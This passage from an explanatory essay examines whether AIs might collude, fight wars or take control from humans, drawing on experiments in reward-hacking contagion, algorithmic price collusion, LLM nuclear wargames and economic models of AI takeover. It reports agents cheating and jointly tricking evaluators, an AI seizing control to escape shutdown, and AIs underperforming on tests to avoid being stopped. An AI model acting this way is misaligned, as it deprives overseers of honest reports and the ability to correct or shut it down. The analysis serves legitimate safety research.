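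Yudkowsky replied that there is some hubris in expecting 20 entities much smarter than us to miss an outcome better for all of them. He acknowledged that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what good those AIs would do if someone built stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that people could use the weaker systems to plan and build strong defenses in advance, so later AIs could plot, but with limited effect.

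Drexler argues only that some arrangements of AIs would prevent collusion, not that all would. This is a good answer to the view that one AI can never safely check another, but it is much less reassuring about a world of rival companies, where nobody designs the whole arrangement. A company that kept its agents isolated and without memory of past work would lose customers to one whose agents could remember a client and negotiate with suppliers. Competition might therefore lead to something closer to the conditions in which Drexler thinks collusion is easy.

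### What experiments have found

Drexler's calculation works only if AIs go wrong independently, and recent evidence suggests that they often don't. In "Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms" (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reported 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents could cheat on their tasks, and some saw a teammate do it first. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

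These last two figures show roughly how much contagion matters. If five checkers each had a 2% chance of cheating and never influenced each other, all five would cheat about once in 300 million cases. If the first still had a 2% chance, but the other four could see what it did and each had a 44% chance of following when it cheated, all five would cheat about once in 1,300 cases. The agents in Vaid's experiments may have concluded that cheating was allowed, as people do when they see colleagues pad their expenses. They were not conspiring against anyone. The experiments show that bad behavior can spread among AIs, which would make a conspiracy easier, but they don't show that AIs prefer each other to humans.

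In 2025 Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues looked for such a preference more directly. They gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same kind of item, one written by a person and one by an AI, and asked them to choose. GPT-4 picked the product with the AI's description about nine times in ten, while a small group of human raters picked it about a third of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific papers and films, where the humans also leaned toward the AI's version.

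If companies let AIs choose suppliers or job applicants, this preference for AI-written text could put people who write for themselves at a disadvantage. But it looks more like a taste for a certain style than loyalty to other machines. The models weren't told which text came from an AI, and they gave up nothing by favoring it.

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found behavior closer to that of Tennenholtz's copy-matcher. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing better, the models also rated it more highly. Recognizing its own kind is one ability an AI would need to cooperate only with its own kind. But rating a summary highly is very different from helping its author deceive a human.

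Research on pricing provides the best evidence that AIs with opposing interests can cooperate at someone else's expense. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one seller cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Collusion was weaker with more sellers, as we would expect from Drexler's argument. Profits ended up 64% of the way to the monopoly level with three sellers and 56% with four.

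Later studies suggest this can happen outside such a simple model. Sara Fish and colleagues found in 2024 that pricing agents based on GPT-4 also settled on high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI agents divided up a market without explicit agreement. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that at German gas stations with a single nearby competitor, profit margins rose only if both stations appeared to have adopted pricing software. They had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices.

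Much like the humans in Yudkowsky's argument, the customers in these markets are harmed by a deal they had no part in. But the algorithms were earning money for their owners, as their owners wanted, so the conflict was between the owners and their customers. The algorithms in Calvano's study also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, whereas AIs planning to overthrow humanity could not practice through repeated attempts.

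Yudkowsky's scenario requires AIs to betray the people they work for to make a deal with each other. Duclaux and colleagues mention recent reports of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, sometimes to their own detriment. The experiments on cheating, writing and prices did not give AIs with different long-term goals a chance to gain by jointly betraying the people they work for, so they don't show how often AIs would take that chance.

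## How war between AI-armed rivals could end human control

Humans could also lose control because AIs, or the countries that use them, fail to cooperate and go to war. This could happen even if no AI wants power. A war might kill nearly everyone, or wreck the governments and industries people use to run the world. Generals might also hand command to machines to win, then find they can't take it back.

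### The flash war

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells a story in which two countries each build AI that monitors the other's weapons, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of armed drones, and threatens to answer any attack with total destruction. In one version, the AI retaliates by itself, and in the other, it reports to human officers who have public orders to retaliate if they see an attack. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the resulting war, which Critch calls a *flash war*, kills everyone.

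The officers in the story make no difference because they follow their orders, but a real officer might disobey. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that Petrov ignored procedure and ask whether a military AI could ever allow that kind of disobedience.

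Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance per year of raising a false alarm like this. If both countries retaliate automatically, the chance of war within fifty years is about 63%. If officers catch nine false alarms in ten, the chance falls to about 10%.

Critch agrees that better detectors would help, but he thinks the threats are also a cause of the war. In the story, a faulty detector leads to deaths only because each country has promised to annihilate the other, the two distrust each other, and they have no way to calm a crisis. He therefore treats mutual deterrence as another robust process, which can end in the same war whether machines or officers carry it out.

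But deterrence may also have prevented wars. Nuclear powers have avoided large wars with each other since 1945, probably in part because they feared retaliation. Yet what makes a threat believable can also make an accident deadly. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because less depends on a human's choice. A country that fears its neighbor therefore has some reason to take officers out of the decision, as in one version of Critch's story.

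A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which gives other sensors time to expose a false alarm. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait even longer before retaliating. But cyberattacks give much less warning. A rapid exchange between two countries' AIs might disrupt the computers that control nuclear weapons, and one side could mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) also worry that AI will speed up escalation and give leaders more information than they can absorb in a crisis.

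Critch thinks a slow war would be less likely to kill everyone, because peacemakers would have more time. But he imagines a long world war in which each side reluctantly builds more and more robots to hunt the other's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left.

### Why rational rivals fight

Countries also start wars deliberately, which is puzzling because war destroys things they could have divided. The political scientist James Fearon tried to explain this in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War".

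Suppose countries A and B both claim a gas field worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40, such as an even split. Fearon gives two main reasons why they might still fight.

One reason countries may fail to reach a deal that avoids war is that they have secrets and an incentive to bluff. Suppose A and B both want something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A has secretly found a way to blind B's radar, which raises its chance of winning to 80% and makes war worth 70 to it. B still believes the odds are even, so it will give up no more than 60. A could reveal its discovery, but then B would fix the radar. If A only hinted at a secret weapon, B would have little reason to believe it, because A would benefit from saying this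 even if it were false.

Countries may also be unable to make promises others can trust. Suppose A has no secret weapon, but its AI is improving so fast that in two years it would have a 90% chance of winning. War would then be worth 80 to A, so A would demand at least 80 and leave B with 20 or less, while B can expect 40 by fighting now. A would be willing to promise B half the field forever, since 50 is more than the 40 A can expect from a war today, but nobody could make A keep that promise once it was stronger. So B attacks, and each side can expect 40 instead of 50.

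Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies this reasoning to superintelligence. Other countries might welcome a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee that it would share the wealth and not dominate them. Without such a guarantee, they may have a self-interested reason to attack first. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds causes that Fearon's two reasons leave out, including national pride, irrational decisions and leaders whose interests differ from their country's.

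AI could help with both of Fearon's problems. The two countries might build an AI inspector together, let it examine A's secret weapon, have it report only that A's chance of winning is 80%, and then erase the inspector. B would now give up as much as 90 to avoid a war, so a deal would be possible. A might also hand control of the gas field to an AI that would always divide it evenly and that A could not change. But B would need to check the AI's goals, which nobody can yet do reliably.

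AI could also make a deal harder to reach. No one has seen two AI-run navies fight, so both sides may be too confident. If each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55 from war, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. Binding threats could lead to the same deadlock. If A's AI irrevocably commits to fight unless A gets 55, B does better to accept 45 than to fight for 40. But B's AI may have made the same commitment before it learned of A's. Together they then demand 110, so they go to war even though both know the odds are even. The faster AIs can make such commitments, the less time people have to prevent this.

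Delaney thinks more openness about AI capabilities would probably reduce the chance of war but could backfire. In the example of the rising power, B attacks because it knows how fast A is progressing. If B had expected A's progress to stall, it would have accepted an even split. Delaney considers believable commitments the most important remedy, but a very difficult one.

### Threats made in good faith

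In the discussion under Critch's post, one commenter described a flash war that starts with well-meant threats. Leaders hand most military decisions to AIs because they wrongly believe the AIs are extremely good at making them. The AIs are mostly aligned and sincerely think hair-trigger threats are the best strategy. They explain the strategy to their leaders and persuade them that it won't lead to catastrophe. Then something sets off the threats, and the war moves too fast for people to intervene. It continues until humanity dies out or can no longer recover.

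Carl Shulman replied that he found it implausible for leaders to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting the risk of mutual destruction. He accepted that bargaining problems might still lead to that outcome, but thought the AIs would have told their leaders how likely it was. If an honest AI said that its strategy carried a 30% risk of annihilation, most leaders would probably look for another strategy.

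The commenter answered that leaders might misjudge what their AIs are good at. If an AI is better than people at supplying troops and planning battles, leaders may assume it is also better at avoiding nuclear war. They might not check this for fear of falling behind, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even leaders who noticed a mistake might not take back control during a war, because pausing their AI could give the enemy a decisive advantage.

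An AI forecasting war between AI-armed great powers would have no earlier wars of that kind to learn from, whereas a weather forecaster can learn from thousands of days. Suppose an AI estimates that each crisis carries a 1% risk of nuclear war, and the true risk is 5%. There is a 36% chance that twenty crises would pass without a war, and the AI's record would then look perfect. Shulman is probably right that a very capable AI would forecast such risks better than people do, but leaders could not tell from its record whether their AI was that capable or only confident.

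### What language models do in simulated crises

Simulations are the closest substitute for practice runs. Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, anything from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

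In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, the crisis escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack, which would strike the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model went at least that far.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
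| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The players could choose from eight kinds of concession, including surrender, but never chose one. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

The simulation also included accidents that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Models reached full nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step and an accident turned it into full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had described one of these steps as "strictly limited to military targets". The accidents were so destructive because the crisis had already escalated so far, which resembles Critch's flash war.

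Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of those games. Someone who tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was safe.

The rules of the game probably explain some of this aggression. The player who escalated further gained territory, so making concessions usually meant losing. A real leader, by contrast, might "win" a nuclear war and still lose several cities. Some scenarios also included a warning that the player's opportunity might never come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effect of deadlines is hard to separate from other effects of the scenarios that contained them. But the rules don't explain everything, because in the same scenario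 Claude and Gemini quickly reached strategic nuclear threats, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much less nuclear use. It asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Gemini recommended actual use most often, but only 1.9% of the time.

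These were single questions, though, and a crisis involves many decisions. A typical game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, or 32 decisions by the two players. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance that at least one would lead to it would be nearly half. The models' advice was also inconsistent, so a president who disliked the first answer might get a different one by asking again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question about escalation five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions.

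Researchers have seen AI models escalate unpredictably in wargames for several years. Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found this in all five models they tested. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two nuclear powers played by AI, and they think nobody yet knows the cause. Models may have learned to escalate from Cold War writing about strategy, or their instructions may lead them to do it. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, suggests that the referee can also cause escalation. A language model refereeing the game may treat an ambiguous troop movement as an invasion that the player never intended. Until researchers can separate these causes, the games are evidence that an AI adviser could be dangerous, but weaker evidence of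 how often one would recommend a nuclear strike.

### Keeping the enemy's weapons under human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear powers except Israel and North Korea have pledged in some form that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But a president can make the final decision and still depend on an AI for the warning, the list of options and the estimate of what the enemy will do.

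Other weapons are under more pressure to become fully automatic. If a commander takes five minutes to approve each move, and the enemy's AI moves every ten seconds, the enemy makes thirty moves for each of the commander's. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, expect military leaders to conclude that it would be irresponsible not to adopt the faster system. A country that won a war this way could still lose control of its army, because no human could follow what the army was doing and the country's leaders might be afraid to slow it down in case the enemy rearmed.

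Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should perhaps insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control of their weapons. A country can distrust enemy officers and still prefer them to a machine that pursues military goals without compassion. It also has a more selfish reason to insist, since an enemy that waits for human approval is easier to beat. Each country could therefore offer to keep its own officers in charge if the other did the same. But as in the prisoner's dilemma, each would rather be the only one to automate, so they would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

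Checking whether humans still make the decisions would be much harder than checking nuclear missiles was. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No such instrument can show how much an officer really decides, and a software update could remove the officer from the decision overnight.

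Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge other objections. Inspections might reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and some critics think arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. Political conditions for arms control are also poor. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for a treaty on military AI, and they discuss smaller steps, such as sharing information to build trust.

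Accidents may also be harder to explain when AI causes them. A country whose pilot fires by mistake can apologize, explain what went wrong and punish the pilot. But if an AI fires by mistake, its owners may not know why, and they can't convincingly promise that it won't happen again. An alert channel like the one the United States and China have agreed to would at least let them quickly tell the other side that it was an accident.

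Human control helps only if the people in charge can use it. The officers in Critch's story were in control and still started the war. Petrov had a few minutes to think and was willing to disregard the computer's warning. An officer with ten seconds and no other source of information would probably do no better than the machine.

### The conquest of Mexico

War could also lead people to rely on AIs they don't trust. People who debate this danger sometimes compare it to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers in a region of millions. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, joined him, and by 1521 tens of thousands of native warriors were helping the Spanish besiege the Aztec capital. The Spanish even fought each other during the conquest, after the governor of Cuba sent an expedition to arrest Cortés. The Tlaxcalans helped defeat the Aztecs but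 ended up under Spanish rule.

One participant in an online debate imagined a similar future in which the United States and China both have misaligned AIs. Each AI tells its own country that the other AI is worse. Most people suspect that their own AI is misaligned, but they obey it because they fear the enemy's more. The AIs fight each other through the two countries until one AI or alliance wins, gaining more control over people as they fight. Similarly, during the Spanish conquest of Mexico, only a minority called for everyone to unite against the Spanish. AIs may therefore not need to conspire with each other to defeat humans if humans are divided enough.

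Another participant objected that the Spanish and the Aztecs developed in isolation, which let one side get far ahead in technology. Modern rivals watch each other closely and find it harder to keep large projects secret. The first participant answered that the British took over much of India after more than a century of trade there. This is a fair reply about isolation, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Smallpox killed a huge number of people in Mexico, including an Aztec emperor, but did not harm most of the Spanish. AIs would also depend, at least at first, on power stations and chip factories that humans run.

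People can also inspect and retrain their AIs, or use some AIs to watch others. Dictators protect themselves from coups in a similar way, by creating rival security forces that spy on each other. But this often makes their armies less effective, so a country in a desperate war might abandon such precautions.

The comparison also assumes that the AIs are misaligned. Cortés was pursuing his own interests and Spain's, whereas an AI loyal to the country using it would be a real ally. But war gives people a reason to use an AI before they know whether it is loyal. A government that expects to lose without its AI may decide that the enemy is the more urgent threat, as the Tlaxcalans did.

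## Whether rivalry, trade or law would protect humans from powerful AIs

After the Spanish conquered Mexico, they wanted its people alive to farm the land, mine silver and pay tribute. AIs that had taken control from humans might also want them alive and working. The fourth premise of the argument is that humans would not have even this protection, because AIs would need nothing from them and humans could not make AIs worse off for mistreating them. Three recent mathematical models lead to quite different conclusions about whether this is likely.

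### An AI that takes only part of what people make

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that wants to make paper clips and doesn't care about people at all. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. If a government can punish theft severely, and is better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc.

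Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AIs control the neighboring territories. If the AI steals everything, people move what they can to a rival that takes less. It can also take a smaller amount, which people will tolerate. Its choice depends on four quantities:

- *S* is what the AI gets in the year it steals everything.
- *T* is what it gets each year if it takes less and people stay.
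- *s* is what it gets each year after people have left.
- *δ* is its patience, the value it now places on one unit of zinc a year from now. It lies between 0 and 1.

Taking less every year is worth *T* / (1 − *δ*) to the AI, and stealing everything is worth *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*). The AI therefore takes less if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2. Stealing everything brings the AI 4 more units than holding back this year, and 4 fewer in every later year. The condition becomes 8*δ* ≥ 4, so the AI holds back if *δ* is at least 0.5. If *δ* is 0.9, holding back is worth 60, compared with 28 for stealing everything.

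The same condition applies if people have nowhere to go, for instance because one AI rules everywhere or the rivals collude. In that case, *s* is still low because people who have lost everything produce less. The economist Mancur Olson used this idea to explain why a bandit who settles in one place, and wants something to take next year, robs people less thoroughly than one who is passing through.

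In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. It will pay if its patience is at least *I*/*E*, where *E* is what it gains from trading and *I* is what it gains from ignoring people and doing something else. If trading is worth 5 and ignoring people is worth 3, its patience must be at least 0.6.

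Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects AIs to be patient because they don't grow old. He also warns that developers who make AIs short-sighted to make them safer might encourage them to steal.

However, this protection is often grim. The AI might enslave people and give them food, medicine and schooling only as far as this made them more productive. Moving to a rival helps only if the rival treats newcomers better.

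Patience can make an AI more dangerous while people are still able to switch it off. Saklakov models an AI that earns one unit per period and faces a 1% chance of shutdown in each. If the AI values each period's earnings at 99% of the previous period's, cooperating is worth about 50 units and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost of the takeover. It therefore gains from seizing control unless the takeover costs more than about 49 units. If it values each period's earnings at only 50% of the previous period's, it gains nothing from a takeover, even one with no cost. Saklakov assumes that a takeover never fails, which makes it look more attractive than it would be. But the result shows that Thompson's argument applies mainly to an AI that people can no longer threaten.

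### Choosing among biased advisers

People might do better with several AIs if they could use each one to correct the others. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI has the goal of helping patients recover, but also of getting the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

Suppose drug A would do a patient 6 points of good and drug B would do 4. A's sponsored AI adds 3 points to A's score and subtracts 3 from B's, and B's AI does the reverse.

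| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 4 |
| Value to A's AI | 9 | 1 |
| Value to B's AI | 3 | 7 |
| Average of the two AIs | 6 | 4 |

Neither AI shares the doctor's goal, but the average of their goals matches it exactly. Collina and colleagues require some weighted average of the AIs' goals to come within a small error, *ε*, of the user's goal for every choice and every situation. The user then does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the user loses at most 2*ε*, or 0.1 when the error is 0.05.

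To see why, suppose the AIs settle on advice that leaves the doctor badly off. If any one of them became fully honest, the doctor would do better. The average of the AIs' goals matches the doctor's goal, so the AIs would also do better on average, and at least one would gain by becoming honest. So the original advice was not a Nash equilibrium. The proof works if an honest AI could lead the doctor to the best choice, or if the doctor tests all the AIs and then relies on the most useful one.

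For rivalry to protect humans, the AIs also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues imagine a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer when two thirds of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor ignores what the defense lawyer is doing, he has no reason to reveal anything, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defense lawyer can then describe half of the guilty defendants the same way as the innocent, and the judge, who acquits when the odds are even, frees them all despite hearing from both sides. A prosecutor who knew what the defense was doing would have a reason to expose it.

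Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of AIs can match a person's goals better than any single AI. They gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions for rating films and compared its ratings with people's. The best mix of these versions had an error more than 70% lower than that of the best single version. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, the error fell by about 52%, but that test used another set of AI ratings in place of human judgments.

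The condition fails if the AIs share an interest that people don't have. If both medical AIs also wanted hospitals to hand more decisions to AI, every average of their goals would include that wish, and adding more AIs like them would not remove it. When the condition holds exactly, the AIs that count toward the average can't all gain by colluding against the user, because anything that harms the user also harms at least one of them. A shared interest removes this protection by making it possible for all of them to gain.

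The user in this model also makes the final decision. The AIs can achieve their goals only by influencing the doctor, so they compete for the doctor's trust. An AI that could order the drugs itself would not need to persuade anyone. The result is encouraging for AIs that only give advice, but it doesn't show that competition would protect people who had already lost control of decisions.

### What an AI would pay for human help

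Mohseni asks whether humans and AIs could reach a bargain that left humans at least as well off as they were before AI. The answer depends on each party's *disagreement point*, what it is left with if bargaining fails. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection would rather pay than have his shop burned down, but he was better off before the gang arrived. Similarly, a peaceful agreement with AIs could be better for humans than no agreement and still leave them worse off than they were before AI.

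Mohseni's model has two main quantities. The first, *θ*, is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without humans. The second, *x_h*, is the share of all resources that humans need in order to be as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people can produce 100 units with their help and 70 without it. Human help is worth 30 units to this AI, so it will give up at most 30% of its resources to get it. In general it will give up at most 1 − *θ*, and humans can stay as well off as before only if

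*θ* < 1 − *x_h*

AI could also make resources more useful to people. If it makes each unit ten times as productive when people use it, they need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as before. Then *x_h* is 0.1, and exchange can protect them as long as *θ* is below 0.9. This assumes that the workers, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on need no more than a tenth of the resources.

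| AI's independence | Most it would give for human help | Could humans stay as well off if they need 10%? | If they need 33%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | 30% | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 5% | No | No |
| 1 | 0% | No | No |

The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit. If greater capability doubles what the AI can produce both with and without people, human help is still worth the same fraction of the total.

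Where the table has a "yes", a good bargain is possible but not certain, because an AI that bargains well will pay people no more than it must to keep them working. Mohseni traces one hypothetical path on which humans need a third of all resources, so the limit on the AI's independence is about 0.67. But the AI's bargaining power also grows along this path, so people become worse off than before AI once its independence reaches about 0.34.

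Competition between AIs can raise the price people receive for their help, but it can't make AIs need that help. If two AIs bid for the same human workers, each will raise its offer until it gains nothing from winning. Neither will offer more than the help is worth, which is 1 − *θ*. When an AI can do 95% as well without people (*θ* = 0.95), the bidding stops at 5%, however many AIs bid.

Competition among humans reduces what an AI has to offer for their help. If several groups can supply the same help and the AI needs only one, they undercut each other until each gets no more than its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. People keep their leverage only if they act together or control something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and other supplies that AIs need. This group stays as well off as before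 until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. Everyone else already needs a well-aligned AI to stay as well off when its independence is 0.5, partly because Mohseni assumes that they bargain from a weaker position.

### When the AI needs no help at all

People could still have leverage over a fully independent AI if they could damage it. In Mohseni's model, they must be able to destroy a larger share of the AI's output than the share of all resources they need. If they need a tenth of all resources, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output. That ability is hard to sustain as the AI grows. A cyberattack that would destroy 20% of an AI's output today would destroy only 0.2% after its output had grown a hundredfold, unless the attackers had improved too.

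Without that leverage, people depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni measures alignment from 0, for an AI that cares only about its own goal, to 1, for one that cares only about human welfare. For an AI that is fully independent, the alignment required is at least

*κx_h* / (*κx_h* + 0.632)

where *κ* is the AI's capability, meaning how much of its own goal it achieves with each unit of resources. The number 0.632 is human welfare before AI, on the model's scale.

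If *x_h* is 0.1, the minimum is about 0.61 for a capability of 10, 0.94 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal with every unit it leaves to people, so it has to care about them more. These values depend on the units used to compare the AI's goal with human welfare, so a developer could not use 0.99 as a target.

The rise in the minimum alignment toward 1 depends on the AI's goal being insatiable, so that more capable AIs put each extra unit of resources to ever greater use. Mohseni also tried many combinations of parameter values in which the AI was independent, bargained well and could do people great harm. The typical alignment required was 0.98 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 when it didn't. The minimum also stops rising if people's ability to use resources improves as fast as the AI's. At a capability of 1,000, the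 minimum would be 0.61 instead of 0.99 if people could live as well as before on a thousandth of all resources.

People have the most leverage before AIs become independent, while they can still stop development. They might stop it even when both sides could gain from continuing, because a weak AI, like the rising power in Fearon's account of war, has trouble making believable promises about what it will do once it is stronger. Mohseni therefore recommends starting early to build ways of binding AIs to future terms, although these would have to hold against AIs far more capable than the ones that agreed to them.

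A rule that people will stop any AI that becomes too capable also gives every capable AI, including aligned ones that want to continue their work, a reason to do badly on tests, unless the tests are likely to detect deliberate underperformance. The tests would no longer show which AIs are capable, and an AI that hid its abilities would not necessarily be misaligned.

### Whether machines can replace what people produce

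The AI in Thompson's model and the one in Mohseni's can both be completely indifferent to people. The models lead to different conclusions mainly because Thompson assumes that the AI loses something when people leave or stop working. In the zinc example, the AI gets 6 units a year while people stay and 2 after they leave.

If the AI could instead put robots in the abandoned mines and get 8 units a year, *s* would be 8 and the condition for holding back would become 2*δ* ≥ 4. No AI can meet that condition, because *δ* can't be more than 1. The AI would rather have the mines without the people, and greater patience would strengthen that preference. Mohseni's fully independent AI is in this position.

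Thompson defends his assumption by arguing that an AI would have better things to do than mine zinc. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. But an AI that could make everything it wanted would have little use for their money.

Thompson and Mohseni also use different standards. Thompson asks whether people would avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they would be as well off as before AI. If people had to pay heavy taxes to an AI forever, they would be disempowered, but the outcome could count as a success by Thompson's standard and a failure by Mohseni's.

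The models are therefore compatible if they describe different periods. Today's AIs rely on people to build their chips, run their power stations and repair their data centers, which gives people a lot of leverage, at least if they act together. The fourth premise becomes true only if robots and AI take over nearly all of that work. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the work AIs depend on still requires humans, because even a very capable AI depends on people if it can't replace a broken electrical transformer itself.

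### Comparative advantage and the horse

Economists' standard reason to expect that human work will keep some value is *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other work to do it than other producers would. In the earlier example, the secretary has a comparative advantage in typing even though the surgeon types faster. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) used this idea in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that people might have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything.

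In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor provides one worth $200. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would give up $1,000 of value, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the doctor. More computing power wouldn't necessarily change this, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it.

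The argument that comparative advantage would protect humans requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to humans. A shortage of chips would be such a limit because people don't need chips to live, but they do need energy and land. Suppose a farm that feeds a worker could instead hold computers earning $50,000 a year, and the worker earns $30,000. She would still have a comparative advantage in something, but she couldn't pay as much for the land as the computers would earn on it.

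Smith acknowledges this danger, and in the 2026 repost of his essay he favors some restriction on data centers so that they never take too much of the land and energy people need. He also thinks chip factories, whose cost has tended to double every four years, may limit AI more than energy does. If so, AI might not compete with people for food and fuel for a long time.

Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something to what AIs produce. For trade to protect people, what they add must exceed what they need to live as well as before. If human help raises an AI's output by 5% but people need 10% of its resources, trade still produces gains, but not enough to cover what people need.

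People who doubt that trade would protect humans usually point to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, trucks and cars had taken over most of their work. Horses could still pull a plow, and their food had not become more expensive. But owners could earn more by finding other uses for the city land that stables occupied and the time people spent looking after horses.

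Mohseni gives a similar example from biology. Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, which were once independent bacteria and now help supply the cell with energy. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do a job they had still been doing for it.

The replacement of horses by cars is a good counterexample to the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living. It is a weaker guide to what will happen to people, who, unlike horses, can own property and vote. People currently own the land, the power stations and the AIs, so their position depends on whether they can keep them when their work is no longer worth much.

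### Whether AIs would respect human property

Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values. On Mohseni's account, Hanson thinks people could retire under such a law and live on the income from their property. Retired people already live this way, and most younger workers don't rob them, despite feeling no special affection for the strangers whose pensions they help to pay.

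Several powerful AIs would have their own reasons to keep such a law. They would need to trade, lend and settle disputes, and an AI that saw the courts take everything from humans might wonder whether it would be next. Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth, and seizing it carries a 5% risk of a breakdown that would cost the AIs 30% of theirs. The AIs would gain 1% and lose about 1.5% on average, so they would do better to leave humans alone. If humans owned 10%, the same risk would be worth taking. Human property may therefore be safest when it is a small part of the economy.

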